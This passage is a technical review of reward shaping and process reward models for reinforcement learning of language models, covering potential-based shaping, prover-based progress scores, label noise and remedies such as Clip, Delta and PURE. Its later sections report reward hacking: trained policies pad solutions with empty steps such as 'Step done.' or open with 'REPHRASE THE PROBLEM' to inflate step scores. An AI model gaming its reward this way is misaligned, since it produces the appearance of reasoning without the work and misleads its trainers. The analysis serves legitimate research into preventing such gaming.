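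This equality also limits how much shaping can help such a learner. In the tree with twenty decisions, an untrained policy's expected update to the first decision is about one two-millionth of the learning rate, and no potential can raise it as long as the method uses full returns. The reward for correct openings avoids the exponential wait because it is not potential-based. It changes the expected update, and the tree's structure happens to make that change harmless. Where success is extremely rare, a designer who uses full returns has to choose between a stronger signal and the general guarantee that the best behaviour stays the same.

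Learners can gain more if they update the estimate for each move from its immediate reward plus the current estimate for the next state, without waiting for the full return. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that potential-based shaping has the same effect on such a learner as starting its estimates at the potential, so the potential acts as an initial guess about how good each state is. On the map, a learner whose estimates all start at zero gets 0.45 for its first move to A and updates towards 0.45. A learner without shaping that starts with an estimate of 0.5 for both moves from A updates towards 0 + 0.9 × 0.5, which is also 0.45. The two learners' updates stay identical throughout training, and so does their behaviour under a broad class of rules for choosing actions.

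The best potential for a state is the highest return obtainable from it. Klassen notes that this choice gives every state in the shaped task an optimal value of zero. On the map, the potential is 1 for A and C, 0.9 for S and B, and 0 for G. Every move then brings a total reward of 0, except the move from A to B, which brings −0.19, so an agent that looks only at the next reward would choose correctly. Computing this potential requires solving the task first, but a rough estimate can still help.

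Ng and colleagues tested such estimates on a square grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners. Each step gave a reward of −1, and a move went in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. Their potential was minus the number of squares to the goal, counted along rows and columns, divided by 0.8 to allow for failed moves. The agent learned faster with this potential, and also with half of it, even though half is a poor estimate of the true values. In a second grid, the agent had to collect numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The potential rose with each flag, and the researchers enlarged the state to record which flags the agent already had. The agent could not give a flag back and collect it again, so it could not use the flags to gain extra reward by looping.

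The distance estimate worked well because the grid was open. If a wall stood in front of the goal, the squares just outside it would have high potentials, and the way round would lead through squares with lower ones. By Wiewiora's equivalence, a value learner would start with high value estimates for the dead end. It would have to visit those squares and correct the estimates one by one before it tried anything else. Given enough time and exploration, it would still find the way round, because shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. But the 1999 theorem sets no limit on how long this takes, so a run with a fixed budget could end first and leave the agent worse off than it would have been without shaping.

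### Advice that depends on history, fades or comes from past attempts

Several extensions let a designer use information that a fixed number per state cannot capture. The simplest is a potential that depends on the whole history, such as the number of different rooms an agent has searched so far. The telescoping sum still works, because it requires only that the trainer subtract the same number on leaving a point in the history that it added on arriving there. All attempts must begin with the same potential and end with a potential of zero. For a language model this is hardly an extension, since the text so far is already its state. Learning is harder for an agent that sees only its present surroundings, because the same move can now bring different rewards for reasons it cannot see. In the flag grid, adding the history to the state avoided this problem.

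Policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES) does not require the advice to have the potential form, but it limits how long the advice influences the agent. The agent learns one set of values from the task's own reward and another from the advice, and it chooses actions by a weighted combination of the two. The weight on the advice falls to zero during training. Suppose the advice on the map favours looping at A. While its weight is high, the agent loops, but it still learns from the task reward that going to G is worth 1 and looping first is worth at most 0.81. Once the weighted advantage that the advice gives to looping falls below that difference of 0.19, the agent goes to G.

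The guarantee depends on keeping the two sets of values separate. Once the weight reaches zero, the agent is an ordinary value learner, and it will find the best policy if the underlying method would find it from that point. It therefore needs to keep exploring and have enough training time left. Bad advice can waste much of the run, but it can't bias the final values. Fading out a bonus in a policy-gradient method gives weaker protection because the policy has no separate record of the task's values. If the policy already loops almost every time, it will rarely sample the direct move it needs to learn from.

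Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, learn the step reward from the agent's own successes and failures. Their method needs no human labels and no measure of distance to the goal. It compares how often a state and action occurred at step h of successful episodes, ŵ⁺, with how often they occurred at step h of failed ones, ŵ⁻. The reward is

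r(s, a) = outcome reward + λ · clip(log(ŵ⁺(s, a) / ŵ⁻(s, a)))

Here λ sets the weight of the step reward, and the clip keeps the logarithm between −β and β. An action that was more common in successes than in failures gets a positive score. An action that never occurred in a success gets −β, whether or not it occurred in failures.

This reward is not potential-based, yet Tsao and colleagues prove that any policy that maximises it also maximises the chance of success. The theorem holds for any collection of past episodes and any positive λ and β. It assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result, that the states and actions are countable, and that the frequencies are exact counts from the data. The proof is roughly that a failing attempt gets the minimum score for every step after the last one that also occurs at the same point in a recorded success. From that shared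 step, the agent could instead have followed the recorded success to its end, earning scores at least as high plus the outcome reward of 1. So a failing attempt is never the best available where success is possible.

The argument doesn't hold when results are partly random, because an action that usually fails gets a high score if it succeeds once by luck.

The guarantee is also weaker than that of potential-based shaping, although the phrase "without changing the optimal policy" in the paper's abstract can obscure this. The theorem ensures that the best policy under the new reward is one of the task's best policies, but some of the others may no longer be optimal. Suppose that on the five-place map all recorded successes went through A, all recorded failures looped until time ran out, and no attempt ever tried C. Moving from S to A then scores 0, because it is equally common in both groups,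 and moving from S to C scores −β. The best policy for the combined reward goes through A, which is a correct solution, but the equally good route through C no longer ties with it. Under the theorem, a late success also counts the same as an early one, so detours that still reach the goal in time are not ruled out.

The experiments used robots that already had some skill. On 16 simulated kitchen tasks from the LIBERO-90 benchmark, final success rates exceeded 80% with both training algorithms. With one algorithm, the new reward either required at most half as many samples as the alternatives or led to a clearly higher success rate. The alternatives included the outcome reward alone, several other learned rewards and, for one algorithm, a vision-language model's estimates of progress. On three tasks from another kitchen benchmark, RoboCasa, the method reached about 90% success, while the others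 produced no improvement. Tsao and colleagues also fine-tuned π₀, a general robot model with 3.3 billion parameters, on four tasks that it initially completed 10 to 30% of the time. With the new reward, it reached 90% success in about half as many steps as with outcome rewards alone.

On a real robot arm, success rose above 80% on all three tasks, including two on which training with outcome rewards alone had failed. Each measurement is based on only 20 attempts.

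None of these runs met the conditions of the theorem exactly. The state spaces were too large for counting, so Tsao and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish steps in successful episodes from steps in failed ones, and converted its output into the ratio. They used one classifier for all step numbers and updated it throughout training, and the physical robot was not strictly deterministic. The results are therefore evidence that the method works on these tasks, while the proof applies to an idealised version of it.

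The advantage also depended on the starting point. When the agent began from scratch with 200 successful demonstrations, the new reward did no better than GAIL, an older method that imitates demonstrations and ignores the outcome reward. Tsao and colleagues suggest that the two methods learned from nearly the same examples in that case, since an untrained agent adds few successes of its own. They list training language models with checkable answers as future work.

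## What should a step's score measure?

Potential-based shaping allows any potential, so it leaves open what a step's score should measure. The choice matters even in a short problem, such as counting the four-person committees that a club with 25 members could choose. There are 25 × 24 × 23 × 22 = 303,600 ways to pick four people in order, which counts each committee 24 times, so the answer is 12,650. Suppose a policy gets this right in 40% of its attempts, and one attempt runs as follows, with hypothetical chances of success.

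| Step | Correctness | Promise (chance of success after the step) | Progress (change in that chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Restates the question | right | 0.40 | 0 |
| 2. Sets up the formula | right | 0.80 | +0.40 |
| 3. Writes the formula out again | right | 0.80 | 0 |
| 4. Multiplies the four numbers and gets 303,000 | wrong | 0.30 | −0.50 |
| 5. Checks the product and corrects it to 303,600 | right | 0.95 | +0.65 |
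| 6. Divides by 24 and answers 12,650 | right | 1.00 | +0.05 |

Steps 1 and 3 are correct but useless, and a correctness score gives both full marks. A promise score rates step 3 twice as high as step 1 only because step 2 had already put the solution in a good position. A progress score gives both 0.

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that a step's score should reflect how much the step helps to reach the answer, since a model may need trivial, repetitive or even wrong steps on the way. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, want a PRM to judge correctness and leave forecasts of success to a separate value model. The disagreement is largely about what the score is for. Correctness scores suit someone checking whether a proof holds, who needs to know that step 4 is wrong however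 likely the policy is to repair it. Progress scores suit someone training a policy to reach right answers, who needs to know which steps to make more frequent.

Promise and progress also depend on who continues the solution. A better mathematician would have a chance of success close to 1 after every step in the table. Zhang's survey of credit assignment makes the general point that changing the policy that continues the solution, or the alternative the step is compared with, changes the quantity being measured, even if papers call all of these quantities "credit".

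### Progress measured by a second policy

Let Qπ(s, a) be the chance that policy π reaches the right answer after adding step a to the text so far, s. Let Vπ(s) be its chance before it chooses the step, which is the average of Qπ over the steps it might take. Progress is then the advantage:

Aπ(s, a) = Qπ(s, a) − Vπ(s)

In a written solution, the chance before a step equals the chance after the previous step, so a step's advantage is its entry in the promise column minus the previous entry.

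Setlur and colleagues first show why a step's score should reflect how much the step changes the chance of success, using a search that can keep only a few unfinished solutions. One step lowers that chance by 0.05, and another, from a weaker position, raises it by 0.20. If the first goes from 0.60 to 0.55 and the second from 0.30 to 0.50, a search that ranks steps by the resulting chance of success keeps the first and may drop the second, even though only the second helped.

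In training, the policy's own advantage adds nothing on average. If the trainer adds it to the outcome reward with weight α, the expected credit for a step becomes

Qπ + α(Qπ − Vπ) = (1 + α)Qπ − αVπ

The term αVπ is a baseline, so it doesn't affect the average update. The remaining terms give the ordinary outcome update multiplied by 1 + α. A policy that almost never succeeds has a further problem, because its chance of success is close to 0 before and after every step, which makes its advantage close to 0 too.

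Setlur and colleagues therefore measure progress with a second policy, the *prover*, written μ. The policy in training still writes the solution, and the prover's chance of finishing it, before and after each step, provides the score. They call the resulting credit the *effective reward*:

Qπ(s, a) + α · Aμ(s, a)

The trainer estimates Qπ from the final results of the policy's attempts. The other term comes from a trained model called a *process advantage verifier* (PAV). To create its training data, sampled solutions were cut off after individual steps and completed 20 times from each cut. A Gemma 9B model learned to predict the share of completions that succeeded. A step's score is the change in that prediction from before the step to after it.

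### Provers that are too strong or too weak

A prover that can solve the problem from anywhere has a chance of success near 1 before and after each step, so useful and useless steps both score about 0. Steps also score 0 with a prover that can never solve the problem. *Best-of-K* provers are a simple family that illustrates the cases in between. A best-of-K prover lets the policy finish the solution K times and succeeds if any completion is right. If one completion succeeds with probability q, the prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^K. Suppose the policy could take either of two steps, one that leaves it with a 10% chance of success and one that leaves it with 30%.

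| Prover | Success after the weaker step | Success after the better step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| K = 1 (the policy itself) | 0.100 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| K = 4 | 0.344 | 0.760 | 0.416 |
| K = 32 | 0.966 | 1.000 | 0.034 |

The contrast between the steps doubles with four tries and almost disappears with 32. In a search with Gemma 2B, Setlur and colleagues also found that K = 4 did better than both K = 2 and K = 32.

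The best K depends on how hard the problem is for the current policy. If the two chances were 0.01 and 0.03, the difference would be only 0.08 with K = 4 but 0.35 with K = 32. If they were 0.6 and 0.8, K = 4 would shrink the difference from 0.20 to 0.02. A prover that suits the start of training can therefore become too strong as the policy improves. Setlur and colleagues describe choosing good provers for a changing policy as an open problem. *RLVP* (2026) recommends checking before training whether a progress measure varies at all among the untrained policy's attempts at the same task, and using only the outcome reward where it does not.

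Telling steps apart is not enough, because a prover could do so and prefer the wrong ones. For an idealised learner that knows all values exactly and takes small updates, Setlur and colleagues prove a lower bound on the improvement from one update. Up to constant factors, it is the learning rate times

variance of Aμ + average of Aμ · Aπ

with both taken over the steps the policy would choose. The variance is large when the prover separates those steps clearly. The average product is negative when the prover favours steps that hurt the policy. Neither term requires the prover to be better than the policy. In their training runs, the small 2B model was the best prover for both the 2B and the 9B policy.

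The prover's chance of success after a step (Qμ) is a much worse reward than the change in that chance due to the step (Aμ). When Setlur and colleagues used Qμ from a strong prover in place of Aμ, the policy learned to begin every answer with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". The line earned a high reward because the prover would probably succeed after it, even though the prover would have been just as likely to succeed without it. They write in their main text that such policies only rephrase the question and fail to solve it. The four answers they print are slightly better, since each goes on to attempt the problem and one, on the sum of five consecutive integers, ends correctly.

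Qμ and Aμ would give the same update if we had exact values for every possible step, because they differ only by a baseline. In practice, training uses only a few sampled steps. If restating the question scores 0.95 and a useful step scores 0.97, whichever one the policy samples is strongly reinforced, and sampling noise hides the small difference between them. Subtracting the prover's chance of success before the step removes most of that reinforcement.

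### Why each step has to keep its own score

Whether a prover has any effect on training depends on a detail that is easy to miss. Let q₀ be the prover's chance of success before the first step and q(h) its chance after step h, so that step h scores q(h) − q(h−1). Many training methods credit a step with the sum of all scores from that step onward. For a solution with H steps, the chances in between cancel, which leaves

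q(H) − q(h−1)

After the last step nothing is left to complete, so q(H) is the outcome, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The sum is therefore the outcome minus q(h−1), which is a baseline because it doesn't depend on step h. On average, only the outcome affects the update, and the trainer was already rewarding that. Crediting steps this way therefore produces the same average update whether the prover is excellent or useless.

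In the committee solution, the scores from step 3 onward add up to 0 − 0.50 + 0.65 + 0.05 = 0.20, which is the outcome of 1 minus the 0.80 chance of success before step 3. Step 3 therefore gets a credit of 0.20 even though it is useless. If another attempt sets up the formula equally well in step 2 but ends in a wrong answer, the scores from step 2 onward add up to −0.40, which is the outcome of 0 minus the 0.40 chance of success before step 2, even though step 2 itself scores +0.40.

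This is potential-based shaping without discounting, with the prover's chance of success as the potential. The final potential equals the outcome instead of zero, which here only counts the task's own reward a second time. The appendix of *Rewarding Progress* gives the same identity in averaged form, as a known lemma used in the proofs. Averaged over the policy's own attempts, the sum of the prover's advantages equals the policy's success rate minus the prover's. The prover's success rate is constant, so maximising this sum is the same as maximising the policy's success rate.

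Setlur and colleagues avoid the cancellation by crediting each step only with its own advantage. Their objective takes the positions it scores from the previous version of the policy and holds them fixed during the update, so later steps' scores don't affect the credit an earlier step receives. The step-level GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* sums later scores, so with progress scores it would cancel most of what a prover contributes, apart from the distortion that standardising the scores introduces. The own-score method of Fan and colleagues would preserve the prover's contribution.

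Own-score credit lacks the general guarantee of potential-based shaping. Suppose the policy would succeed 60% of the time after step X and 50% after step Y, while the prover's advantage is −0.1 for X and +0.1 for Y. With α = 3, the value Setlur and colleagues used for the 9B policy, X gets 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 and Y gets 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. The policy shifts towards Y, as it would for any α above 0.5. Exact scores limit the harm, but a learned verifier's scores may not. With exact scores, a step that makes the right answer unreachable leaves the prover with no chance of success, so no other step at that point can score lower.

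### The reported gains and their cost

Setlur and colleagues trained Gemma 2B and 9B on MATH. Both policies reached a final test accuracy more than 7 points higher with the effective reward than with outcome rewards alone (over 6 points, according to the abstract), and needed about a sixth as many training iterations to reach a given accuracy. They report that earlier PRMs with automatic labels had added only 1 to 2 points. For the 2B policy, the share of problems solved at least once in N attempts was also more than 7 points higher at every N up to 128. Setlur and colleagues attribute this to exploration, since a useful step in a failed attempt still earns its progress score.

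These 2024 results come from small models whose answers were limited to 512 tokens, and the sixfold figure leaves out the compute used to make the verifier. Labelling more than 300,000 openings with 20 completions each took about six million completions, while the 2B policy's training run, with 10,000 iterations and a batch size of 32, used about 320,000 solutions. Completions are shorter than full solutions, and one verifier can serve several runs, but the labelling clearly took a significant amount of compute.

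Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured such overhead in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*. They cut each solution at five points, sampled four continuations from each cut, and gave each of the six segments a progress reward equal to the change in estimated success. Their main policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B, again on MATH. After equal numbers of updates, the progress reward led outcome-only GRPO by 1.5 points. But the continuations made up 91% of all generated tokens, so the same token budget allowed 50 updates with the progress reward and 584 without it. The progress reward trailed by 14.3 points at equal tokens and by 7.8 at equal training time.

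Versions that needed less computation narrowed the gap. In a further study with longer answers, Singh and colleagues gave four variants as much training time as GRPO needed to use its token budget. The variants finished 1.1 to 5.2 points behind GRPO. The smallest deficit, from the variant with a single continuation per cut, was within the statistical uncertainty. They also replaced the continuations with a simple regression that predicted success from the policy's internal activations. Crediting each segment with the change in this prediction gave about the same accuracy as GRPO at equal tokens and 1.2 points less at equal time.

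This is strong evidence against sampling continuations throughout training, at least for small models on problems of this kind. The experiment isn't a replication of Setlur and colleagues' work, because Singh and colleagues used the policy as its own prover. On average, that should produce the same update as outcome rewards, with less noise at best, so the theory roughly predicts a small gain per update. We won't know whether a separate prover is worth the extra compute until someone compares the two methods with labelling included in the compute budget.

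### When a wrong step gets a good label

Provers and most automatically trained PRMs both rely on a count of how many completions end in the right answer. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes the two usual ways to turn this count into a label. A *soft* label is the share of the K completions that succeed, and a *hard* label is 1 if at least one succeeds and 0 otherwise.

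Labels estimated from completions depend on q, the probability that the completing model reaches the right answer from a given step. A hard label marks a step correct if at least one of K completions succeeds, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − q)^K, the best-of-K formula. With eight completions, a wrong step that the model repairs 10% of the time is labeled correct 57% of the time. If a problem is so hard that the model finishes it from a correct step only 5% of the time, that step is labeled wrong 66% of the time. *SCAN* (2025) traces the errors in such labels mainly to the limits of the completing model.

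Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, measured the consequences by training PRMs on labels from different sources and testing them in two ways. In one test, ProcessBench, the PRM must identify the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. The F1 score is high only if the PRM does well both on solutions with errors and on those without. In the other test, the PRM picks one of eight solutions and is scored only on whether its final answer is correct.

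| Source of the step labels | Training examples | Finding the first error (average F1) | Picking one of eight (average accuracy, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completions, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3 |
| Completions, the team's own data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Language model as judge, the team's own data | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| Human labellers, PRM800K | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

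Human labels did best at finding errors, despite having the fewest examples. On the other test, the team's own completion labels beat the judge and the human labels by a point or less, but a majority vote among the eight solutions scored 66.2%, higher than all four PRMs. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues attribute the reversal to solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, which they found more often on harder problems. A PRM that rejects such a solution judges the steps correctly but loses a point because the final answer is right.

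The two tests reward different targets, and whether a completion label is wrong depends on what it is for. A high label on a wrong but repairable step is an error if the label is meant to measure correctness, but appropriate if it is meant to measure promise or progress.

Mixing up the targets also causes errors when a program combines step scores into one score for a solution. If each score is the probability that a step is correct, given the steps before it, multiplying the scores makes sense. But promise scores already reflect the chances for the rest of the solution, so multiplying them counts the same risk repeatedly. For the committee solution, the product is 0.40 × 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.30 × 0.95 × 1.00, or about 0.07, even though the answer is right. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues found that PRMs trained on completion labels were better at choosing solutions when only the last step's score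 was used, while products and minimums worked better for PRMs trained on human or judge labels.

For scores meant to measure correctness, *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* recommends keeping a solution as training data only if the completions and a language model judge place the first error at the same step. This filter discarded about 60% of the 860,000 examples. A PRM trained on the rest found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels, and far better than one trained on all the completion labels. After filtering, hard labels (correct or incorrect) worked better than soft ones (the fraction of completions that succeeded). The best rule counted a step as correct if at least one of its eight completions succeeded, and stricter thresholds did worse on both tests.

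Progress is the difference between two estimates, so it contains the sampling error of both. With eight completions per estimate and a true chance of success of 0.5, each estimate has a standard error of about 0.18, and the difference has a standard error of 0.25. A single score therefore can't show whether a step raised the chance of success by 0.1. Averaging over many steps reduces this error a good deal. In the main experiment by Singh and colleagues, the randomness of the continuations accounted for only 4% of the mean squared size of an update, even with four continuations per cut.

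### Tying step scores to the final answer

Two recent methods try to define step scores so that together they determine the outcome. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, call theirs *conditional reward modelling*. A solution enters a "wrong state" when it can no longer lead to the right answer. Their model estimates h(t), the probability that this happens at step t, given that it has not happened before. The step's reward is

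r(t) = log(1 − h(t))

The product of 1 − h(t) over all steps is the probability that the solution never enters a wrong state, and so ends correctly. Each reward is the logarithm of one factor, so the rewards sum to the logarithm of that probability. If three steps carry risks of 0.1, 0 and 0.5, the probability of a right answer is 0.9 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the rewards are −0.11, 0 and −0.69. The model learns to give right solutions a high product and wrong solutions a low one, and to place the risk in a wrong solution at the step labelled as its first error.

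No step can earn a positive reward under this definition. Restating the question gets 0 because it carries no risk of error, but setting up the right formula also gets at most 0, so the score is closer to correctness than to progress. Zhang, Shan and colleagues derive the reward from potential-based shaping and describe the potential as the log-likelihood of eventually reaching a correct answer. But their formula gives the probability that no state so far is wrong, which is 1 at the start of every problem, however hard.

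The shaping theorem also offers less protection than the derivation suggests, because the method is meant to work without checked answers, which leaves no task reward for the shaping to preserve. The whole return is the potential of the final state, which is the model's own estimate of whether the solution is correct. In effect, the method trains the policy on a learned outcome score divided among the steps.

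The method brought small gains when used to choose among solutions. Given 32 solutions per problem from Qwen2.5-3B on a 500-problem subset of MATH, it chose a correct one for 56.6% of problems, compared with 55.2% for the best alternative. With eight solutions, an ordinary PRM did better, scoring 54.2% to the method's 53.0%. The training data came from Math-Shepherd, so which step is labelled as the first error depends on which mistakes the completing model could recover from.

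*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained without step labels. The method is based on the principle that a solution is wrong if and only if at least one of its steps is wrong. The same intuition underlies training methods that give a solution its lowest step score. The model estimates the probability p(t) that the first t steps contain an error, and training compares a combination of these probabilities with the correctness of the final answer.

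The obvious combination is the maximum, but it failed in their preliminary experiments. The complete solution contains every error made on the way, so the model learned to judge only the last step and gave all earlier openings the same uninformative value. It had become an outcome reward model. Jia, Fang and colleagues instead use a weighted sum:

predicted chance that the solution is wrong = Σ w(t) · p(t), with w(t) proportional to exp(p(t) / temperature)

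Openings that look more likely to contain an error get more weight, but every opening gets some. Suppose a wrong solution has three steps, and the model's estimates for the openings ending at each step are 0, 0 and 1. If the maximum were used, the solution would already score 1 and the model would have nothing left to learn from it. At a temperature of 1, the weighted sum is only 0.58, so the model can still improve by raising its estimates for the earlier openings. Every opening in a right solution should get a low estimate. The estimate for an opening common to many right solutions therefore stays low, and estimates rise where wrong solutions start to differ from right ones.

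Jia, Fang and colleagues prove that, at a low enough temperature, the true labels are the unique optimum of this training problem, except for openings that have probability zero. They report that the method finds errors and selects solutions better than earlier PRMs trained only on final answers. The proof assumes that error-free openings are at most a fixed number of times as common in wrong solutions as in right ones. This assumption fails if a problem is so hard that nobody reaches the right answer from a certain correct opening, and final answers alone then can't distinguish that opening from a mistake. Completion labels have the same weakness. The principle also requires a label for whether the solution contains an error, but the experiments use the correctness of the final answer. This trains the model to treat every step as sound when a solution reaches the right answer through faulty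 reasoning.

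## Why do models trained on step scores add useless reasoning steps?

Step 3 of the committee solution repeats a formula from step 2, but a PRM that scores correctness still gives it full marks. This becomes a problem when a trainer adds up a solution's step scores. If nearly every acceptable step scores above zero, each extra copy raises the total, as each trip through B did on the five-place map.

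### Ten empty steps against one right answer

Suppose a correct final answer earns a reward of 1, and the PRM gives an empty step, such as "Step done.", a score of 0.2. Ten empty steps then add 10 × 0.2 = 2 to the reward, twice as much as a correct answer. The policy would earn 3 if it both solved the problem and padded the solution, but the reward gives it little incentive to keep the answer correct. If padding lowered its chance of success from 30% to zero, it would lose 0.3 on average, which is less than the 0.4 it would gain from two empty steps.

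More generally, let α be the weight on the step scores and R the reward for a right answer. An empty step pays whenever

α · (score of the step) > R · (drop in the chance of success that the step causes)

A smaller α or a larger R makes the model less likely to sacrifice a correct answer for higher step scores. The model still has an incentive to add useless steps, because a step that has no effect on the answer increases the total reward whenever α is above zero.

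Limiting the length of solutions caps the total of the step scores, but it also encourages very short steps. With a 1,000-token limit, a policy could write 20 proper steps of 50 tokens each and score 0.95 on every one, for a total of 19. If it instead wrote 250 steps of four tokens and scored only 0.2 on each, its total would be 50. So a PRM can score proper steps far higher than empty ones and still reward the policy for replacing proper steps with empty ones.

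### A return of 146.42

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with PPO, tested it on MATH, and found that it added useless steps. A right answer added 5 to the reward, and each step added its score from a process reward model (PRM), which was at most 1. To label steps for the PRM's training, a larger model completed the solution eight times from each step, and a step counted as correct if at least one completion reached the right answer. An empty step hardly changes a completion's chance of success, so it would usually get the same label as the step before it.

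The table gives accuracy (%) on the MATH test problems, first when the model always picks its most probable next token and then when it samples. Clip and Delta are corrections Gao and colleagues proposed.

| Reward in training | Most probable token | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.90 | 16.79 |
| Right answers only | 30.58 | 27.05 |
| Right answers and an outcome reward model | 30.57 | 27.12 |
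| Right answers and summed step scores, after 1 epoch | 11.16 | 14.68 |
| The same with standardised step scores, after 2 epochs | 29.66 | 27.14 |
| The same with standardised step scores, after 5 epochs | 12.36 | 12.84 |
| Right answers and Clip | 30.30 | 28.40 |
| Right answers and Delta | 30.68 | 27.96 |
| Right answers and Clip followed by Delta | 31.44 | 28.20 |

After one pass through the training questions with summed step scores, the model's accuracy fell to less than half of what it had been before training, and its solutions became much longer, with many more steps. Training with the outcome reward model didn't lengthen solutions and left accuracy unchanged, so using a learned scorer isn't enough by itself to cause padding.

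Standardising the step scores only delayed the damage. It shifts the average score to zero, so steps that score below average now lower the total reward, but a policy can still keep raising it by adding more above-average steps.

In one printed sample from a model trained this way, the problem is to find the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35. The solution begins with "Understand pattern.", "Find known numbers." and three similar lines, which name the stages of a solution without carrying them out. These five lines each score between 0.93 and 0.98 and total 4.78, nearly as much as the 5 points for a right answer. The solution ends with an emoji and the single words "ready" and "nothing", which score 0.20, 0.12 and 0.13. Its return is 146.42. Since no step can score more than 1, the solution must have had more than 140 steps, even if its answer was right.

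The PRM gave the last steps low scores, and a program choosing among solutions by their lowest step score would have rejected this one. Summing the scores hid the problem, because even a poor step added a little to the total.

Gao and colleagues checked this explanation without a training run by padding existing solutions by hand and comparing their returns with those of the originals. In one example, they took a correct solution to a word problem about sharing baseball cards and either added lines such as "Step done." and "Step end.", repeated a step from the middle, or repeated the sentence that states the answer. When the step scores were summed, the nonsense lines and the repeated middle step each raised the return far above the original's, although neither helped solve the problem.

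They also tested two common remedies for excessive length, subtracting a penalty for each step and dividing the total score by the number of steps. Under each remedy, some padded solutions still scored higher than the originals. An added step raises the penalized total if it scores more than the penalty, and it raises the average if it scores above the current average.

The same thing can happen outside mathematics. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trained a model to write critiques and rewarded it for matching human ones. At first, the reward measured only how many of the human points the model covered, so the model wrote too many critiques, since an extra one could raise the reward but never lower it. When the reward also accounted for superfluous critiques, the model later began to repeat identical ones. Its solutions became very long, and its process reward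 rose while its outcome reward fell.

### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues proposed two ways to limit what padding can earn. *Clip* subtracts a threshold η from every score and replaces any positive result with zero:

reward for step k = min(score of step k − η, 0)

*Delta* subtracts the score of the next step:

reward for step k = score of step k − score of step k+1

Under Delta, the second-to-last step keeps its whole score and the last step gets 0, because the final-answer check already rewards that step. The trainer can also apply Clip before taking the differences.

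The following table applies these rules to one list of hypothetical scores, with η = 0.5.

| Step | Score | Clip | Delta | Clip, then Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sets up the formula | 0.95 | 0 | +0.55 | +0.10 |
| 2. Makes a slip | 0.40 | −0.10 | −0.50 | −0.10 |
| 3. Corrects the slip | 0.90 | 0 | +0.70 | +0.30 |
| 4. "Step done." | 0.20 | −0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| 5. "Step done." | 0.20 | −0.30 | +0.20 | −0.30 |
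| 6. States the answer | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 3.55 | −0.70 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Total without steps 4 and 5 | 3.15 | −0.10 | 0.95 | 0 |

With plain summation, the two empty steps raise the total by 0.40. With Clip, they lower it by 0.60. With Delta, the total stays at 0.95, the score of the first step, no matter how many steps the policy adds.

Clip still allows padding that scores well. A step that restates the question and scores 0.98 gets a reward of 0, so a model can repeat it a hundred times without penalty. Clip also makes 0 the highest possible reward for any step. A policy can reach that by reasoning without error or by giving an answer with no reasoning at all, and only the reward for right answers favours reasoning.

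Delta's total comes from the same cancellation as in potential-based shaping, but Delta credits individual steps differently. Gao and colleagues prove that, starting from any step before the last, the rewards through the end add up to that step's own score plus the reward for a right answer. Every step except the last is therefore credited with its own score, much as in the methods of Setlur and colleagues and of Fan and colleagues, and the guarantee of potential-based shaping doesn't apply.

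Delta weakens the incentive to pad but doesn't remove it. After step 3 in the table, the policy could state the answer, which gets nothing from the PRM because it is the last step, or write "Step done." first and get a credit of 0.20. If it still reaches the right answer afterwards, the empty step has the higher credit. Under plain summation, the first of ten empty steps would have had an advantage of 2 over stating the answer at once. The incentive under Delta is a tenth of that, but it still favors padding. Applying Clip first changes the credit for the empty step to −0.30. An empty step that scores above the threshold gets 0, the same as finishing.

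In the tests with padded solutions, both corrections kept the returns within bounds, and Clip lowered them further as the repetition grew longer. In training, both prevented the collapse, but their gains over rewarding right answers alone were small. The combination did best by the first measure, with 31.44% against 30.58%. Gao and colleagues also tried the combination on five other Qwen models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Across all six models, it raised sampled accuracy on MATH by between 0.4 and 1.8 points over right answers alone. When the models always chose the most probable token, the combination was ahead on five models by less than a point and behind on one by 0.4 points. The published results have no error bars, so they are better evidence that the corrections prevent the collapse than that the step scores improve reasoning.

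### Crediting a solution with its worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, started from a mismatch between the two uses of a PRM. Programs that choose among finished solutions often judge each one by its lowest step score, while trainers add the scores up. As *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out, a few high scores can then make up for a wrong step. Cheng and colleagues used the minimum in training too, in a method called PURE. If step w has the lowest score in a solution, the credit for step t is

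the lowest score from step t to the end, if t is no later than w

0, if t comes after w

Every step up to and including the worst one receives the worst step's score as credit, and later steps receive none. Adding steps can't raise this credit, because extra scores can't raise the lowest one. But the credit loses a good deal of detail, since a correct opening step gets the same amount as the mistake that follows it.

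PURE approximates the minimum by multiplying each score by a weight that grows as the score falls:

weight of step i = exp(−score of step i / T) / sum of the same expression over all steps

The trainer then adds up the weighted scores as usual. The main experiments used T = 0.1. At this setting, a clearly wrong step gets nearly all the weight, but padding can still slightly raise the total for a solution without one. For example, if the only step scores 0.80 and the policy adds ten empty steps that score 0.90 each, the weighted sum rises from 0.80 to about 0.88. No matter how many of these steps the policy adds, the gain can't exceed 0.10.

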